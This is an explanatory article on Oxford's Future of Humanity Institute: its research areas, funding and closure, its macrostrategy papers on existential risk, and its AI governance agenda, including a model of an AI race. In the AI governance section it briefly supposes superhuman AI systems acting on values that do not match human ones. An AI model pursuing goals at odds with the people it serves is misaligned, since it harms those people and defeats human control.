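# The Future of Humanity Institute's Research Areas and Priority Questions

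## What was the research areas page, and how did it change?

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group at Oxford University that studied the long-term prospects of humanity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005, with money that the donor James Martin gave through what is now the Oxford Martin School. It was meant to run for three years but ran for nineteen, until Oxford closed it on 16 April 2024. It brought philosophers together with mathematicians, computer scientists and economists, and had around 40 staff at its peak, just before the Covid-19 pandemic. Anders Sandberg (2024), one of its researchers, tells its history in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* and warns that his account is neither unbiased nor complete.

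FHI's website had a page that divided the institute's work into research areas. Most of these concerned existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanently and drastically destroying humanity's potential. Under this definition, a collapse that some people survive but from which civilisation can never recover is an existential catastrophe. A war that kills hundreds of millions but leaves the survivors able to rebuild falls under global catastrophic risk instead. Two FHI researchers, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, later tied the concept to the expected value of the future, so that whether an event is existential depends on how much of that value it destroys, regardless of whether anyone survives.

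### How FHI chose its questions

In 2016, after a redesign of its website, FHI published its rules for choosing topics. A question had to be critically important for humanity's future and unduly neglected, and the researchers needed some idea of how to answer it or at least gain some useful new insight.

The third test explains a lot about how FHI worked. Many enormous questions are neglected because nobody knows where to start on them, and a group that chose topics by importance and neglect alone would end up working mostly on those. So FHI spent much of its time finding out whether a topic could be studied at all. Sandberg describes the routine as getting a first nontrivial result, using it to attract other people, and handing the topic over once it could continue without FHI. Under that plan, a successful research area should eventually leave the page.

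This thinking predates 2016. In an April 2006 progress report, Bostrom called FHI's agenda "opportunistic", meaning that FHI pursued questions it could analyse and where an insight would be most valuable. That description covers importance and tractability but not neglect, although the staff argued from early on about which worthy topics to leave to others.

FHI's treatment of human enhancement, the use of medicine or technology to raise people's abilities, shows how it applied the tests. Its first major project was ENHANCE, an EU-funded study of the ethics and social impact of enhancement that ran from 2006 to 2008, and the subject remained a main focus for several years. By 2010 academics and the public were still keen on it, which counts against it on the neglect test. FHI had also come to think that its likely impact over the coming years was small compared with that of global catastrophes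 and artificial intelligence. A few people, including Sandberg, continued related work, but the institute shifted its focus to other subjects. Meanwhile, its work on AI grew. Bostrom started a book on existential risk in 2009, but the chapter on AI grew so much that he published it as a separate book, *Superintelligence*, in 2014. By then FHI had hired two technical AI safety researchers.

FHI could take up a research area because it met the three tests or, especially in the early years, because someone would pay for it. At first FHI had three salaried researchers besides its director, and Sandberg admits that they sometimes worked on less relevant topics to pay the bills. By his count, they produced 40 journal papers between November 2005 and July 2007, some of them written mainly to satisfy a grant. Later the insurer Amlin paid £0.9 million for a project on what happens when a whole industry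 relies on the same few imperfect models of catastrophe. Sandberg says the work was useful but not a natural fit, and FHI handed it on. Between 2005 and 2016, about 60% of FHI's funding came from the Oxford Martin School, 20% from Amlin and 20% from private donors. According to the Oxford Martin School's *The Future of Humanity Institute*, the School's direct funding ended in 2012, though Sandberg counts a further £1.2 million up to 2014 from one of its programmes.

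### The page from 2015 to 2024

The earliest sign of the page is a link in a job notice, *Future of Humanity Institute is hiring*, which had a deadline of 6 January 2016. A copy in a mailing list archive, *Job openings on AI and xrisk at FHI*, dates the notice to December 2015, so the page is older than the 2016 redesign. Its contents that month are unknown, but the vacancies give a fair idea of FHI's direction. Three of the four posts were about AI, covering technical safety, policy and strategy. The fourth was on a project, funded by the European Research Council, about how to make decisions when the possible outcomes include catastrophe and the models are not trusted. Someone asked under the notice whether FHI was short of money or of people, and the reply was that it was people by a long way.

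The first full list of areas is from the following year. In its annual review for 2016 the Future of Humanity Institute gave four core areas:

- macrostrategy, the study of how actions today may connect to long-term outcomes for humanity;
- technical AI safety;
- AI strategy;
- biotechnology safety.

According to Sandberg, three interests had formed in FHI's first years: enhancement and other technologies that could change the human condition, global catastrophic and existential risks, and how to think about such uncertain things. AI had been one topic among many, but now it took up two of the four areas. Enhancement was no longer a top-level area, though FHI continued to mention it in its descriptions of macrostrategy and biosecurity.

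The four areas stayed the same in 2017, but their labels changed slightly. In an update on the first three months of that year, the Future of Humanity Institute shortened "biotechnology safety" to "biorisk" and gave each area a one-line definition. AI safety meant computer science techniques for building safer systems. AI strategy meant understanding how geopolitics, governance structures and strategic trends would affect the development of advanced AI. The *Q2 2017 FHI Quarterly Update* repeated the same four definitions.

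By this time FHI had a large American funder, Open Philanthropy, whose interests matched its own. By Sandberg's figures, Open Philanthropy gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. It recorded at the time that FHI planned to put £1 million of the first grant into its unrestricted reserves, which stood at about £327,000. The second grant was for risks from advanced AI, biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and macrostrategy. Open Philanthropy said the largest shares were for a training programme for young researchers and for staff in biosecurity and AI governance. The areas covered by the grant were FHI's own under slightly different names, so researchers no longer had to change their topics to fit a grant.

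The result was an attempt to expand in nearly every direction. In *Join our rapidly growing research teams*, a hiring notice from 2019, the Future of Humanity Institute named its most visible areas as macrostrategy, technical AI safety, the Center for the Governance of AI, and biosecurity. AI strategy had become a centre with a name and a team, and biorisk had become biosecurity. Then came eight areas in which FHI was "looking to build capacity":

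- **AI ethics and philosophy of mind:** which computations are conscious, and which digital minds (minds that run on a computer) matter morally for their own sake.
- **Transparency and surveillance:** whether surveillance could help to prevent existential risks, and how to design global information systems.
- **Philosophical foundations:** among other things decision theory, infinite ethics (how to compare outcomes that contain infinite value), anthropics (how to reason from the fact that one exists to observe anything) and cluelessness (what to do when the long-run effects of an act are beyond anyone's guess).
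- **Grand futures:** the physical limits of what an advanced civilisation could do, and the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why there is no sign of aliens.
- **Cooperative principles and institutions:** what makes cooperation work at different scales, and where a small effort would make it likelier.
- **AI ethics:** the moral problems of present and future uses of AI.
- **AI capabilities:** what current systems can and cannot do, and how their abilities are likely to grow.
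- **Nanotechnology:** routes to atomically precise manufacturing, and what it would mean strategically.

The list covers what FHI wanted to study. "AI ethics" appears twice, and the foundations entry is very broad. FHI hoped to make its final offers by the end of September 2019. Sandberg's account of the last years describes programmes in two of the eight areas, digital minds and grand futures.

There is little evidence of how the page changed in the years after that. FHI rewrote its mission statement in 2020, for at least the seventh time since 2005. That version was the last, because FHI lost the ability to update the site in 2022. Sandberg does not explain how this happened. The Longterm Wiki, a reference site, reproduces a capture of the page from 7 April 2024, nine days before FHI closed. It lists four focus areas, which include AI governance but not digital minds. Other parts of the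 site were also dated. Sandberg cites a capture from the same day in which a page on the Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre, which FHI had opened in 2016, was still filed under research areas.

On 16 April 2024, a landing page with a four-paragraph statement replaced the whole site, according to the journalist Tom Ough in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. FHI's former staff have since expanded that page into a memorial site, which lists the institute's key papers under twelve headings. These include AI safety, AI governance, biological risk and digital minds. Macrostrategy has no heading of its own, and its papers appear under existential risk, grand futures, longtermism and several others.

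### Why the 2024 page was out of date

In April 2024 the page still listed AI governance, which should no longer have appeared as the work of an FHI team because the team had left the university in 2021 and become an independent organisation. FHI lost access to the site in 2022, which explains why nobody corrected the page in the last two years, but not why nobody corrected it in the months between the team's departure and the loss of access. Perhaps nobody got round to it, or perhaps FHI still regarded the subject as its own, since the memorial site has a 2022 governance paper by Toby Ord on lessons from the development of the atomic bomb.

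The absence of digital minds is easier to explain, because most of the work probably came too late to be added. Sandberg says the programme began under the philosopher Robert Long in FHI's final years. The memorial site lists three papers under that heading, one by Bostrom from 2006 and two others from 2022 and 2023. FHI had long been interested in the subject and declared it an area for growth in 2019, but most of the visible work came out when the page could no longer change. Sandberg gives no exact start date, however, and if the programme was running well before 2022, then FHI chose not to give it an entry.

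No known version of the research areas page lists digital minds. Another version might settle the matter, and the place to look is FHI's second, sparser website, at a different Oxford address. Its home page describes the institute in a few lines but doesn't list research areas. The site also had pages for a *Macrostrategy Research Group* and a *Biosecurity Research Group*, each with a one-line summary that repeats the 2017 definition almost word for word. A vacancies page, *Open Positions at FHI*, links to a list of research areas, but no copy of that list has been found, nor has a page for a digital minds group.

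### The freeze and the closure

According to Sandberg, the Future of Humanity Institute's trouble was with its host, the Faculty of Philosophy, which froze hiring and fundraising starting in 2020. He gives no month, but the institute was still advertising for researchers in macrostrategy and AI governance after its update for January to March 2020, so the freeze probably began later that year. In late 2023 the Faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining staff's contracts.

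FHI's staffing policy made it unusually vulnerable to a hiring freeze. Because dismissing anyone at Oxford is close to impossible, FHI gave people contracts of two or three years and offered extensions to perhaps 30% of them. Without a steady flow of new arrivals, it would shrink as contracts ended. More money could not prevent this. A large part of the £13.3 million from 2018 remained unspent, which Sandberg attributes to the freeze and to the Faculty's limited capacity to handle recruitment.

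He calls the final years a "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". One administrator invented a unit of work, the Oxford, equal to reading and writing 308 emails. It had taken that many emails to get one small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it.

The university's account of the closure is much shorter. A spokesperson told Cherwell, Oxford's student newspaper, that closing FHI had been a "difficult decision". A spokesperson told the Oxford Times that Oxford regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had decided to close FHI after doing so. The university also acknowledged FHI's contribution to the field and expected researchers elsewhere in Oxford to continue the work. It did not explain the freeze or answer the complaint about bureaucracy in either statement.

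Cherwell's reporters also mentioned a controversy over Bostrom, and the fraud case against Sam Bankman-Fried, a prominent supporter of effective altruism. FHI had close ties to that movement, which aims to do the most good with given resources. Neither can have caused the freeze, which began about two years before Bankman-Fried was arrested in December 2022. The university has not said whether they influenced the decision about contracts in 2023.

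Sandberg blames FHI as well as the Faculty. He writes that FHI invested too little in university politics to build a stable relationship with its hosts, and that it several times misjudged how its messages would sound to other parts of the university. It also kept the informal habits of a small group for too long as it grew. This account is plausible and consistent with everything the university has said, but it is incomplete because the Faculty has never publicly given its reasons.

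## What did the macrostrategy group ask, and what did it find?

Macrostrategy was the broadest of FHI's research areas. On the group's page, FHI called existential risk a key part of the subject, but it also listed topics as varied as game theory, the Fermi paradox and population ethics (how to compare outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist). Most of the work falls under four questions. Which facts or arguments would most change humanity's priorities? How likely is extinction, and from what? Is there anyone else in the universe? And how should people decide when their calculations may be wrong?

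FHI used the term "crucial consideration" for a fact or argument that radically changes which course of action looks best. Sandberg compares it to discovering that one has been holding the map upside down, and says that much of the group's work was an attempt to find more such considerations.

### From speed to safety

The best-known example, *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003), is two years older than FHI. It asks what humanity loses by settling space later rather than sooner. The supercluster of galaxies around the Milky Way has roughly 10^13 stars, whose energy goes unused. If each star could support ten billion people, every second of delay loses the potential for more than ten trillion lives. If minds could run on computers, the loss is more like 10^29 lives a second. Bostrom cares that these figures are huge, and not much about their exact values.

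Bostrom argues that this should lead a utilitarian, who wants as much total well-being as possible, to put reducing existential risk ahead of speed, even though it looks like an overwhelming reason to hurry. Galaxies last for billions of years, and nobody alive can shift the date of space settlement by more than years or decades, so a delay wastes only a tiny fraction of the future, while extinction wastes all of it. He estimates that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. If the resources stay usable for a billion years, for instance, one percent of that time is 10 million years.

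The argument rests on the ethical premise that value adds up, so a happy life counts for no less when many other people are also happy or when it comes later. Bostrom thinks he can relax this premise a good deal. Only some significant part of what matters has to add up in this way, and that part could include friendship or noble character as well as pleasure. The argument also allows some discounting of the future.

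Bostrom's case for putting safety first is weaker for people who see no loss when a possible person never comes into existence. On their view, extinction is bad because it kills the people who are alive, each of whom loses about 40 years of life. That is terrible, but Bostrom puts it in the same range as poverty and disease. Extinction becomes far worse if people alive today have even a 1% chance of living long enough to enjoy the settlement of space. But then speed matters again, because they may die of old age if caution delays settlement. The case for safety first is therefore secure only for those who count merely possible people, and philosophers have disagreed for decades about whether to count them.

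### How much of the danger is natural?

Existential risk is hard to estimate directly because there are no past human extinctions to count, and any list of hazards might leave one out. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses how long humans have survived to set an upper limit on the risk. If the risk of extinction in any year is a constant m, the chance of surviving for t years is e^(-mt). *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, and the chance of surviving that long was e^(-200,000m).

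A high value of m makes that chance very small. For the chance to be at least one in a million, m can be at most 13.8 divided by 200,000, or about 1 in 14,000 a year. For it to be at least 10%, the limit is 2.3 divided by 200,000, or about 1 in 87,000 a year. Over a century, these limits come to roughly 0.7% and 0.1%. Counting from two million years ago, when the first members of the genus *Homo* appeared, lowers the second limit to 1 in 870,000 a year. These figures show how lucky humanity must have been if the true risk is that high, not the probability that it is.

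One objection is that only survivors can do this calculation. Species that died out early could not, so those doing it will always find that they survived, however dangerous their past was. FHI researchers Milan Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom had worried about this, and in 2010 they named a bias of this kind the "anthropic shadow".

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that survivors of a dangerous past should still not expect a long past. Suppose that, on average, natural disasters wipe out a species like ours after a thousand years, while science takes a million years to appear. A few lucky species would still develop science, but typically within about a thousand years, because the slower ones would already be dead. Their scientists would look back on a thousand years of history, not 200,000. When science arises by a single chance event, as in this example, correcting for the bias raises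 the stricter limit by a factor of less than two and the looser one by a factor of only about 1.2.

The reply fails if science always takes nearly 200,000 years to develop, because then nobody can be early and a long past is no evidence of safety. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find such a rigid timetable implausible. They point out that surviving 200,000 years with a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 would take extraordinary luck. (They give the odds as 1 in 200 million, but their own formula gives about 1 in 485 million.) It would be odd to allow for that much luck while ruling out any chance that science came early. Archaeology gives some support for a variable timetable, though art is not science. Art and advanced tools appear in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, but modern behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. The fossils of other species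 are better evidence, since their survival has little to do with whether humans are around to study them, and they also fit the limits. *Homo erectus*, for instance, lasted more than 1.7 million years.

The limits apply only to dangers that have stayed the same or shrunk since prehistory, which excludes nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. For comparison, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use John F. Kennedy's estimate that the Cuban missile crisis had between a one in three and an even chance of ending in nuclear war. If one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, an assumption they admit is speculative, the extinction risk that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times the loosest natural limit. Still, natural risk is so low that human-made risk doesn't have to be very high to exceed it.

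### When the calculation may be wrong

New technologies have no 200,000-year record, so people have to calculate the risk. In 2010 Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Sandberg found a problem with such calculations. For very unlikely disasters, Sandberg explains, the chance of a mistake in the theory, the model or the arithmetic can be larger than the calculated probability. If physicists put the chance of an experiment destroying the Earth at one in a billion, but one safety analysis in a thousand has a serious flaw, nearly all the uncertainty is about what happens if the analysis is flawed. The one-in-a-billion figure doesn't measure that risk. The three researchers applied this reasoning to particle accelerators and found the earlier safety analysis somewhat lacking.

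Mistakes like this do happen. Before the American nuclear test Castle Bravo in 1954, scientists calculated a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. The actual yield was 15 megatons, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. Fortunately, scientists at Los Alamos had been right when they calculated during the Second World War that a nuclear explosion would not set fire to the atmosphere.

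Someone who knows that a number is unreliable still has to decide what to do about it. The Future of Humanity Institute evidently did not think it had worked out how, since it was still looking for people to work on decision theory and cluelessness in 2019.

### The Vulnerable World Hypothesis

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) uses Castle Bravo as one of several near misses in an argument about technology in general. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far the balls have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He imagines that physicists in the 1930s had discovered how to make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, some metal and a battery. He sees no good way out for that world, because banning physics would only make people curious and nobody could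 confiscate all the glass.

His hypothesis has two conditions and a consequence:

1. Technological development continues.
2. The world stays in what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing terrible crimes. No institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. And people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.
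3. In that case, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely.

Bostrom defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade, which is far short of extinction. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability, which call for different remedies.

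| Type | What goes wrong | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | The bomb made of glass, metal and a battery | Policing that stops almost every attempt, in every country |
| 2a | Powerful states have strong reasons to use a destructive technology | Nuclear arsenals that favour whoever strikes first | Global governance |
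| 2b | A great many people each gain from doing slight damage | Global warming several times worse than the real one | Mainly global governance |
| 0 | People use a technology in good faith and it has a hidden flaw | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More caution, which helps only if everyone else is cautious too |

Bostrom arrives at policing and governance largely by ruling out the alternatives. Stopping all technological development is unrealistic, and permanent stagnation would be an existential catastrophe by his own definition. He favours holding back dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, but expects this mostly to buy time. Changing people's motives would do little about Type 1. He guesses that halving the number of would-be destroyers would cut the risk by only 5% or 10%, because the number of such people needed to ruin civilisation with a new weapon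 might be anywhere from one to hundreds.

The remaining option is surveillance on a scale no state has tried. In Bostrom's "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software looks for suspicious behaviour, and officers check whatever it flags. He estimates that covering the whole world would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world GDP. Because the system would take years to build and a dangerous discovery might leave only days or hours to react, he considers building it in advance and leaving most of it switched off.

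The main objection is that someone would eventually turn the system on for the wrong reasons. Bostrom raises this risk himself, calling it "turnkey totalitarianism", and concedes that if a bad ideology took over a world government, political progress might end permanently. He replies that the system could require the consent of several independent parties, and that a careful project in calm times might prevent a worse one started in a panic. He also thinks some extra risk of tyranny might be worth accepting.

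This last answer is in tension with *Astronomical Waste*. A tyranny that never ends could count as an existential catastrophe, but civilisation could recover from a disaster that kills 15% of humanity. Someone who accepts the earlier paper could therefore believe the Vulnerable World Hypothesis and still reject the Panopticon. Bostrom allows for this, since he claims only that the hypothesis is one reason for stronger policing and global governance, and he doesn't try to weigh it against the opposing reasons.

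The economist Robin Hanson, an FHI associate, had already criticised a draft in a 2018 blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He had yet to see data showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage, whether with guns, germs or computers. He also worried that "bad cases make bad law", meaning that very unlikely, extreme scenarios are a poor guide to policy. The lack of a trend makes it harder to argue that the world should start building the surveillance system now, but it doesn't refute Bostrom, since one black ball is enough and it might come without warning.

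### Are we alone?

The group studied alien civilisations because astronomers have never found any, and one possible explanation is that technology tends to destroy the civilisations that invent it. Hanson had argued that some step on the way from dead matter to a civilisation spread across the stars must almost always fail, and he called that step the Great Filter. Humanity has already been lucky if the step is the origin of life, but if it comes after the invention of advanced technology, humanity still has to face it and will probably fail.

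Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that the lack of any sign of alien civilisations should not surprise us. Researchers usually estimate the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, from the rate at which stars form to the lifetime of a civilisation. Most people put in a single best guess for each factor, as if they were certain of it.

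A toy example shows what goes wrong. It multiplies nine factors, each equally likely to be anything between 0 and 0.2. If all nine are set to the midpoint of 0.1, the chance of a civilisation around any given star is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it has none is less than 1 in 10^43. If each factor is instead drawn at random from its range, and the draw is repeated for many galaxies, the average is still 100 civilisations, but a few very crowded galaxies account for most of them and 21% of galaxies are empty.

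In the real Drake equation, the most uncertain term is how often life begins on a suitable planet. Sandberg and colleagues represent this rate by a distribution centred on one origin of life per planet, a generous assumption, with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. The resulting mean is 27 million civilisations per galaxy, and the median is 0.32. Before any observations of the sky are considered, the model gives a 52% chance that humanity is alone in the galaxy and a 38% chance that it is alone in the observable universe. The failure to find other civilisations raises the first figure to between 53% and 99.6% and the second to between 39% and 85%. Searches for signals from nearby stars barely change the figures, but the absence of any sign that aliens have settled the galaxy raises them substantially if settlement is possible and humans would recognise it.

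The range of 50 orders of magnitude is a judgement call, and a chemist with firmer views about the origin of life would get different percentages. But the effect does not depend on that range alone. When Sandberg and colleagues instead combined other researchers' published estimates at random, they still found a 30% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 10% chance that we are alone in the observable universe.

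As for the Great Filter, the lack of any sign of alien civilisations should mostly change people's estimates of how often life begins, because that is what they were least sure of. The median estimate for the share of planets with life falls by a factor of at least 7, and in one version by 10^37, while the estimated lifetime of civilisations falls by a factor of about two at most. The empty sky is thus very weak evidence that civilisations destroy themselves, and lends little support to the Vulnerable World Hypothesis. This would change if scientists could estimate the probability of the early steps towards intelligent life to within seven orders of magnitude. Finding life that began independently elsewhere in the solar system would greatly narrow that uncertainty, and would be worrying because it would make the empty sky stronger evidence of self-destruction.

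### Whose values?

*Democratising Risk* (2021) is a sharp attack on this research by Cremer and Kemp, who were based at FHI and at its Cambridge counterpart, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They argue that the field grew out of a "techno-utopian approach" that combines three uncommon beliefs: total utilitarianism; transhumanism, the view that it would be valuable to explore ways of living beyond the human; and strong longtermism, the view that in some situations people should choose whatever is best for the very long run.

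Cremer and Kemp think these beliefs are built into the definition of existential risk. In Bostrom's scheme, humanity fails if it never reaches technological maturity, so a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technical progress would be an existential catastrophe, as would extinction in a nuclear war. They doubt that many people would agree. In one survey they cite, fewer than a quarter of philosophers were consequentialists, let alone total utilitarians. Cremer and Kemp accept that an unpopular view may be correct, but consider it reckless to rely on only one view, especially if it might be used to justify extreme measures. They want researchers to study extinction separately from the ethics of extinction, and they want a more diverse field with democratic control over its policy advice. In a later book chapter, Cremer and Kemp (2024) add that the approach suits the interests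 of elites who are contributing to the risk.

Part of this criticism has a good answer. The limit on natural extinction and the Fermi calculation do not depend on anyone's ethics, and the Vulnerable World Hypothesis measures disaster in deaths and lost income, which nearly everybody cares about. Putting two outcomes under one heading also does not make them equally bad. Bostrom can also point out that *Astronomical Waste* does not require utilitarianism, but Cremer and Kemp have a fair reply. Many moral theories give reasons to prevent extinction, but it doesn't follow that they place nearly all value in the far future, and the case for ranking existential risk above everything else depends on that further claim.

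Their call for democracy met a more practical objection from within effective altruism. If consensus or a vote decided which research to fund, hardly anyone would fund the neglected subjects that FHI existed to study. This objection is persuasive about research grants, but much less so about making everyone wear a camera, because the people wearing the cameras would surely expect a say.

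## What did the AI governance group ask before it left the university?

Bostrom's case for stronger global governance was about dangerous inventions in general, while FHI's AI governance group focused on AI. The group began from the worry that the world could still end up in trouble even if technical AI safety succeeded. Sandberg writes that getting people to develop and deploy safe AI, even with a technical solution, was "an entirely separate set of problems".

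Allan Dafoe, a specialist in international politics, joined FHI in 2017 to set up its Governance of AI Program. A year later this became the Centre for the Governance of AI, or GovAI, which grew into FHI's largest team. Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, gives four ways that advanced AI could lead to catastrophe:

- Lie detection, mass surveillance and autonomous weapons could make a totalitarian state almost impossible to overthrow.
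- Sudden shifts in military power could tempt a great power into a preventive war, or a crisis could escalate faster than people can manage.
- Superhuman AI systems could act on values that don't match human ones.
- Competition could force everyone to keep giving up what they care about in order to keep up.

Only the mismatch of values is a technical failure, since an AI system that obeys a dictator is working as designed. Dafoe expects safety work to take time and money that a laboratory racing its competitors may not want to spend, so even a mismatch of values depends partly on politics.

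Dafoe asks the reader to imagine that, a year from now, a leading laboratory concludes that a big push of 6 to 24 months would probably give it superhuman abilities in fields such as persuasion, hacking or AI research itself. Someone would have to advise the laboratory, its government and everyone else on what to do, and Dafoe sees AI governance largely as the job of having good advice ready by then.

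### The agenda and the four headings

Dafoe divides the field into three clusters and compares them to building a new city. The technical landscape corresponds to facts such as the price and strength of steel. AI politics corresponds to the developers, residents and businesses who want different things. Ideal governance corresponds to the master plan they would agree on if they could cooperate.

In the technical cluster, Dafoe first asks whether progress will be sudden and broad. If most of the important abilities arrive at once, there is no point in working out their order. This could happen through an "overhang", where a breakthrough suddenly makes a large existing stock of computers or data useful. He also asks whether new AI abilities will favour attack or defence, and how much safety will cost. If safety adds 1% to 10% to the cost of a system, he thinks modest effort will prevent catastrophe.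 Some people expect safety to cost more than the system itself. If they are right, governments may need far more drastic measures.

The politics cluster covers questions from domestic politics to war. Dictators have always needed soldiers willing to fire on a crowd, and Dafoe asks what happens when autonomous weapons remove that check. He asks whether a few companies will capture most of the profits from AI, and whether countries will then compete to tax them less. He also asks when a state would take control of AI research, what could set off an international race, and how to stop one.

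Dafoe sketches four international bodies, of increasing strength, for stopping a race. The weakest sets safety standards, which he considers feasible and almost certainly worth pursuing. The second also checks compliance and authorises sanctions, and the third enforces the rules itself. The strongest would develop the dangerous technology and have a monopoly on it, as some proposed for atomic energy after the Second World War. Dafoe asks what could persuade the great powers to accept this, since he doesn't assume they would.

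Under ideal governance, Dafoe asks which values different groups could agree on, and which institutions could keep the world safe without becoming tyrannical. He sees a tension between security, which may require close surveillance of AI projects, and the freedom of people and states to run their own affairs. Bostrom faced the same difficulty with his Panopticon. Dafoe admits that ideal governance is the least developed part of the agenda and of the field.

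When the Future of Humanity Institute advertised for governance researchers in 2019, it used four headings instead of three. The Future of Humanity Institute (2020) repeated them word for word.

| Agenda, 2018 | Hiring notices, 2019 and 2020 | What the notices ask |
|---|---|---|
| Technical landscape | Technical landscape | What will AI systems be capable of, and when? |
| AI politics | Strategic landscape | Which geopolitical effects matter most, and how can people steer them for the common good? |
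| Ideal governance | Ideal governance | Which norms and institutions would we ideally create? |
| No separate cluster | AI policy | What can governments, researchers and firms do today? |

"Strategic landscape" sounds narrower than "AI politics" because the notices mention only geopolitics, probably for brevity. Dafoe (2019) still included domestic politics and public opinion in slides from June of that year. The bigger difference is the policy heading, which he explained as turning long-term goals into concrete near-term steps. Policy had been its own cluster in a 2017 draft of the agenda, so the team dropped it and then brought it back. A likely reason is that the team had very little policy to recommend in 2017.

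### Why the questions were hard to share out

In September 2017, Carrick Flynn, who handled recruitment at FHI and managed its AI strategy programme, explained that many talented people wanted to help, but FHI could not use most of them because the questions were too tangled to delegate. According to the EA Forum's *Disentanglement research* entry, Flynn coined the term "disentanglement research" for work in areas where the core concepts, questions and methods are still poorly defined. He cited Bostrom as a model of someone who did it well.

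Whether a government should set up a national AI laboratory depends on whether the laboratory would start an arms race, which depends on how fast AI progresses and who is ahead. Nobody had agreed on how to describe the possible paths of progress, let alone on which was likely. Someone had to separate these questions before an economist or a lawyer could answer one. Flynn, who had tried to do this and failed, thought that few people could, and that the only good way to identify them was by whether they had done it before.

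He concluded that most policy work had to wait. He was confident of only three recommendations to governments: fund safety research, commit to the common good, and avoid an arms race. He thought most people who wanted to help should build their skills and move into positions of influence, so that they would be ready once the direction was clear.

One reader replied that waiting also had drawbacks, because governments were going to make AI policy anyway, and if the people most worried about safety stayed silent, others would frame the debate and gain the influence. This objection is strong because Flynn's reason for caution, that early policies are hard to reverse, applies equally to the policies other people would pass in the meantime. Flynn later marked his essay as no longer endorsed. Dafoe's advice in the agenda was more relaxed. He said researchers should weigh importance, tractability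 and neglect, but the simplest rule was to pick the question that grabbed them and "start furiously working".

### A model of an AI race

FHI had analyzed one of these questions several years earlier. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) expresses the fear of an AI race as a small mathematical model.

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and each chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

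A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's AI works, the payoff is 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Now take two teams that know each other's capability, with the leader ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the rival can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − D, so overtaking is worth about s − D to it. Staying behind is worth s(1 − e), because the leader succeeds with probability s and the rival then gets 1 − e. Overtaking doesn't pay as long as

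s − D ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ D/e.

The leader can therefore choose a safety level of D/e, up to the maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, safety is 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the same lead allows safety of 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40%.

This makes enmity the most promising thing to work on. To reduce it, Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between nations and groups, sharing discoveries and merging projects. They see less hope of changing µ, the importance of skill relative to risk-taking, because it depends mostly on the technology. When µ is close to zero, skill hardly matters and every team drops all precautions.

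They also vary the number of teams and what the teams know. For µ = 2, which means that the largest possible gap in skill is twice what a team can gain by abandoning all precautions, their formulas give the following chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
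| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Adding teams increases the risk in every row, as expected. Surprisingly, knowing more about the teams' strength increases it too. Teams that can see they are closely matched have a reason to skimp on safety, while teams that know nothing about anyone's strength are safest at every setting of the model.

Both patterns have exceptions. When each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, extra teams reduce the danger, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team rarely wins against many others. With enmity at 0.5, five teams become safer than two once µ passes about 3.8. When µ and enmity are both low, it can be safer for the teams to know everything than for each to know only its own capability. The model therefore doesn't support secrecy in general, and Armstrong and colleagues say secrecy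 can also get in the way of building trust.

The model leaves out a lot. Armstrong and colleagues mention that real teams would be unsure of their rivals' strength, would dislike some rivals more than others, and would adjust to one another over time. For policy, the biggest omission is any way for teams to sign an agreement and check that the others are keeping it. Safety has no commercial value in the model, whereas real companies may be careful because accidents lead to lawsuits and lost customers. Only the first AI matters in the model, which is wrong if several similar systems arrive close together.

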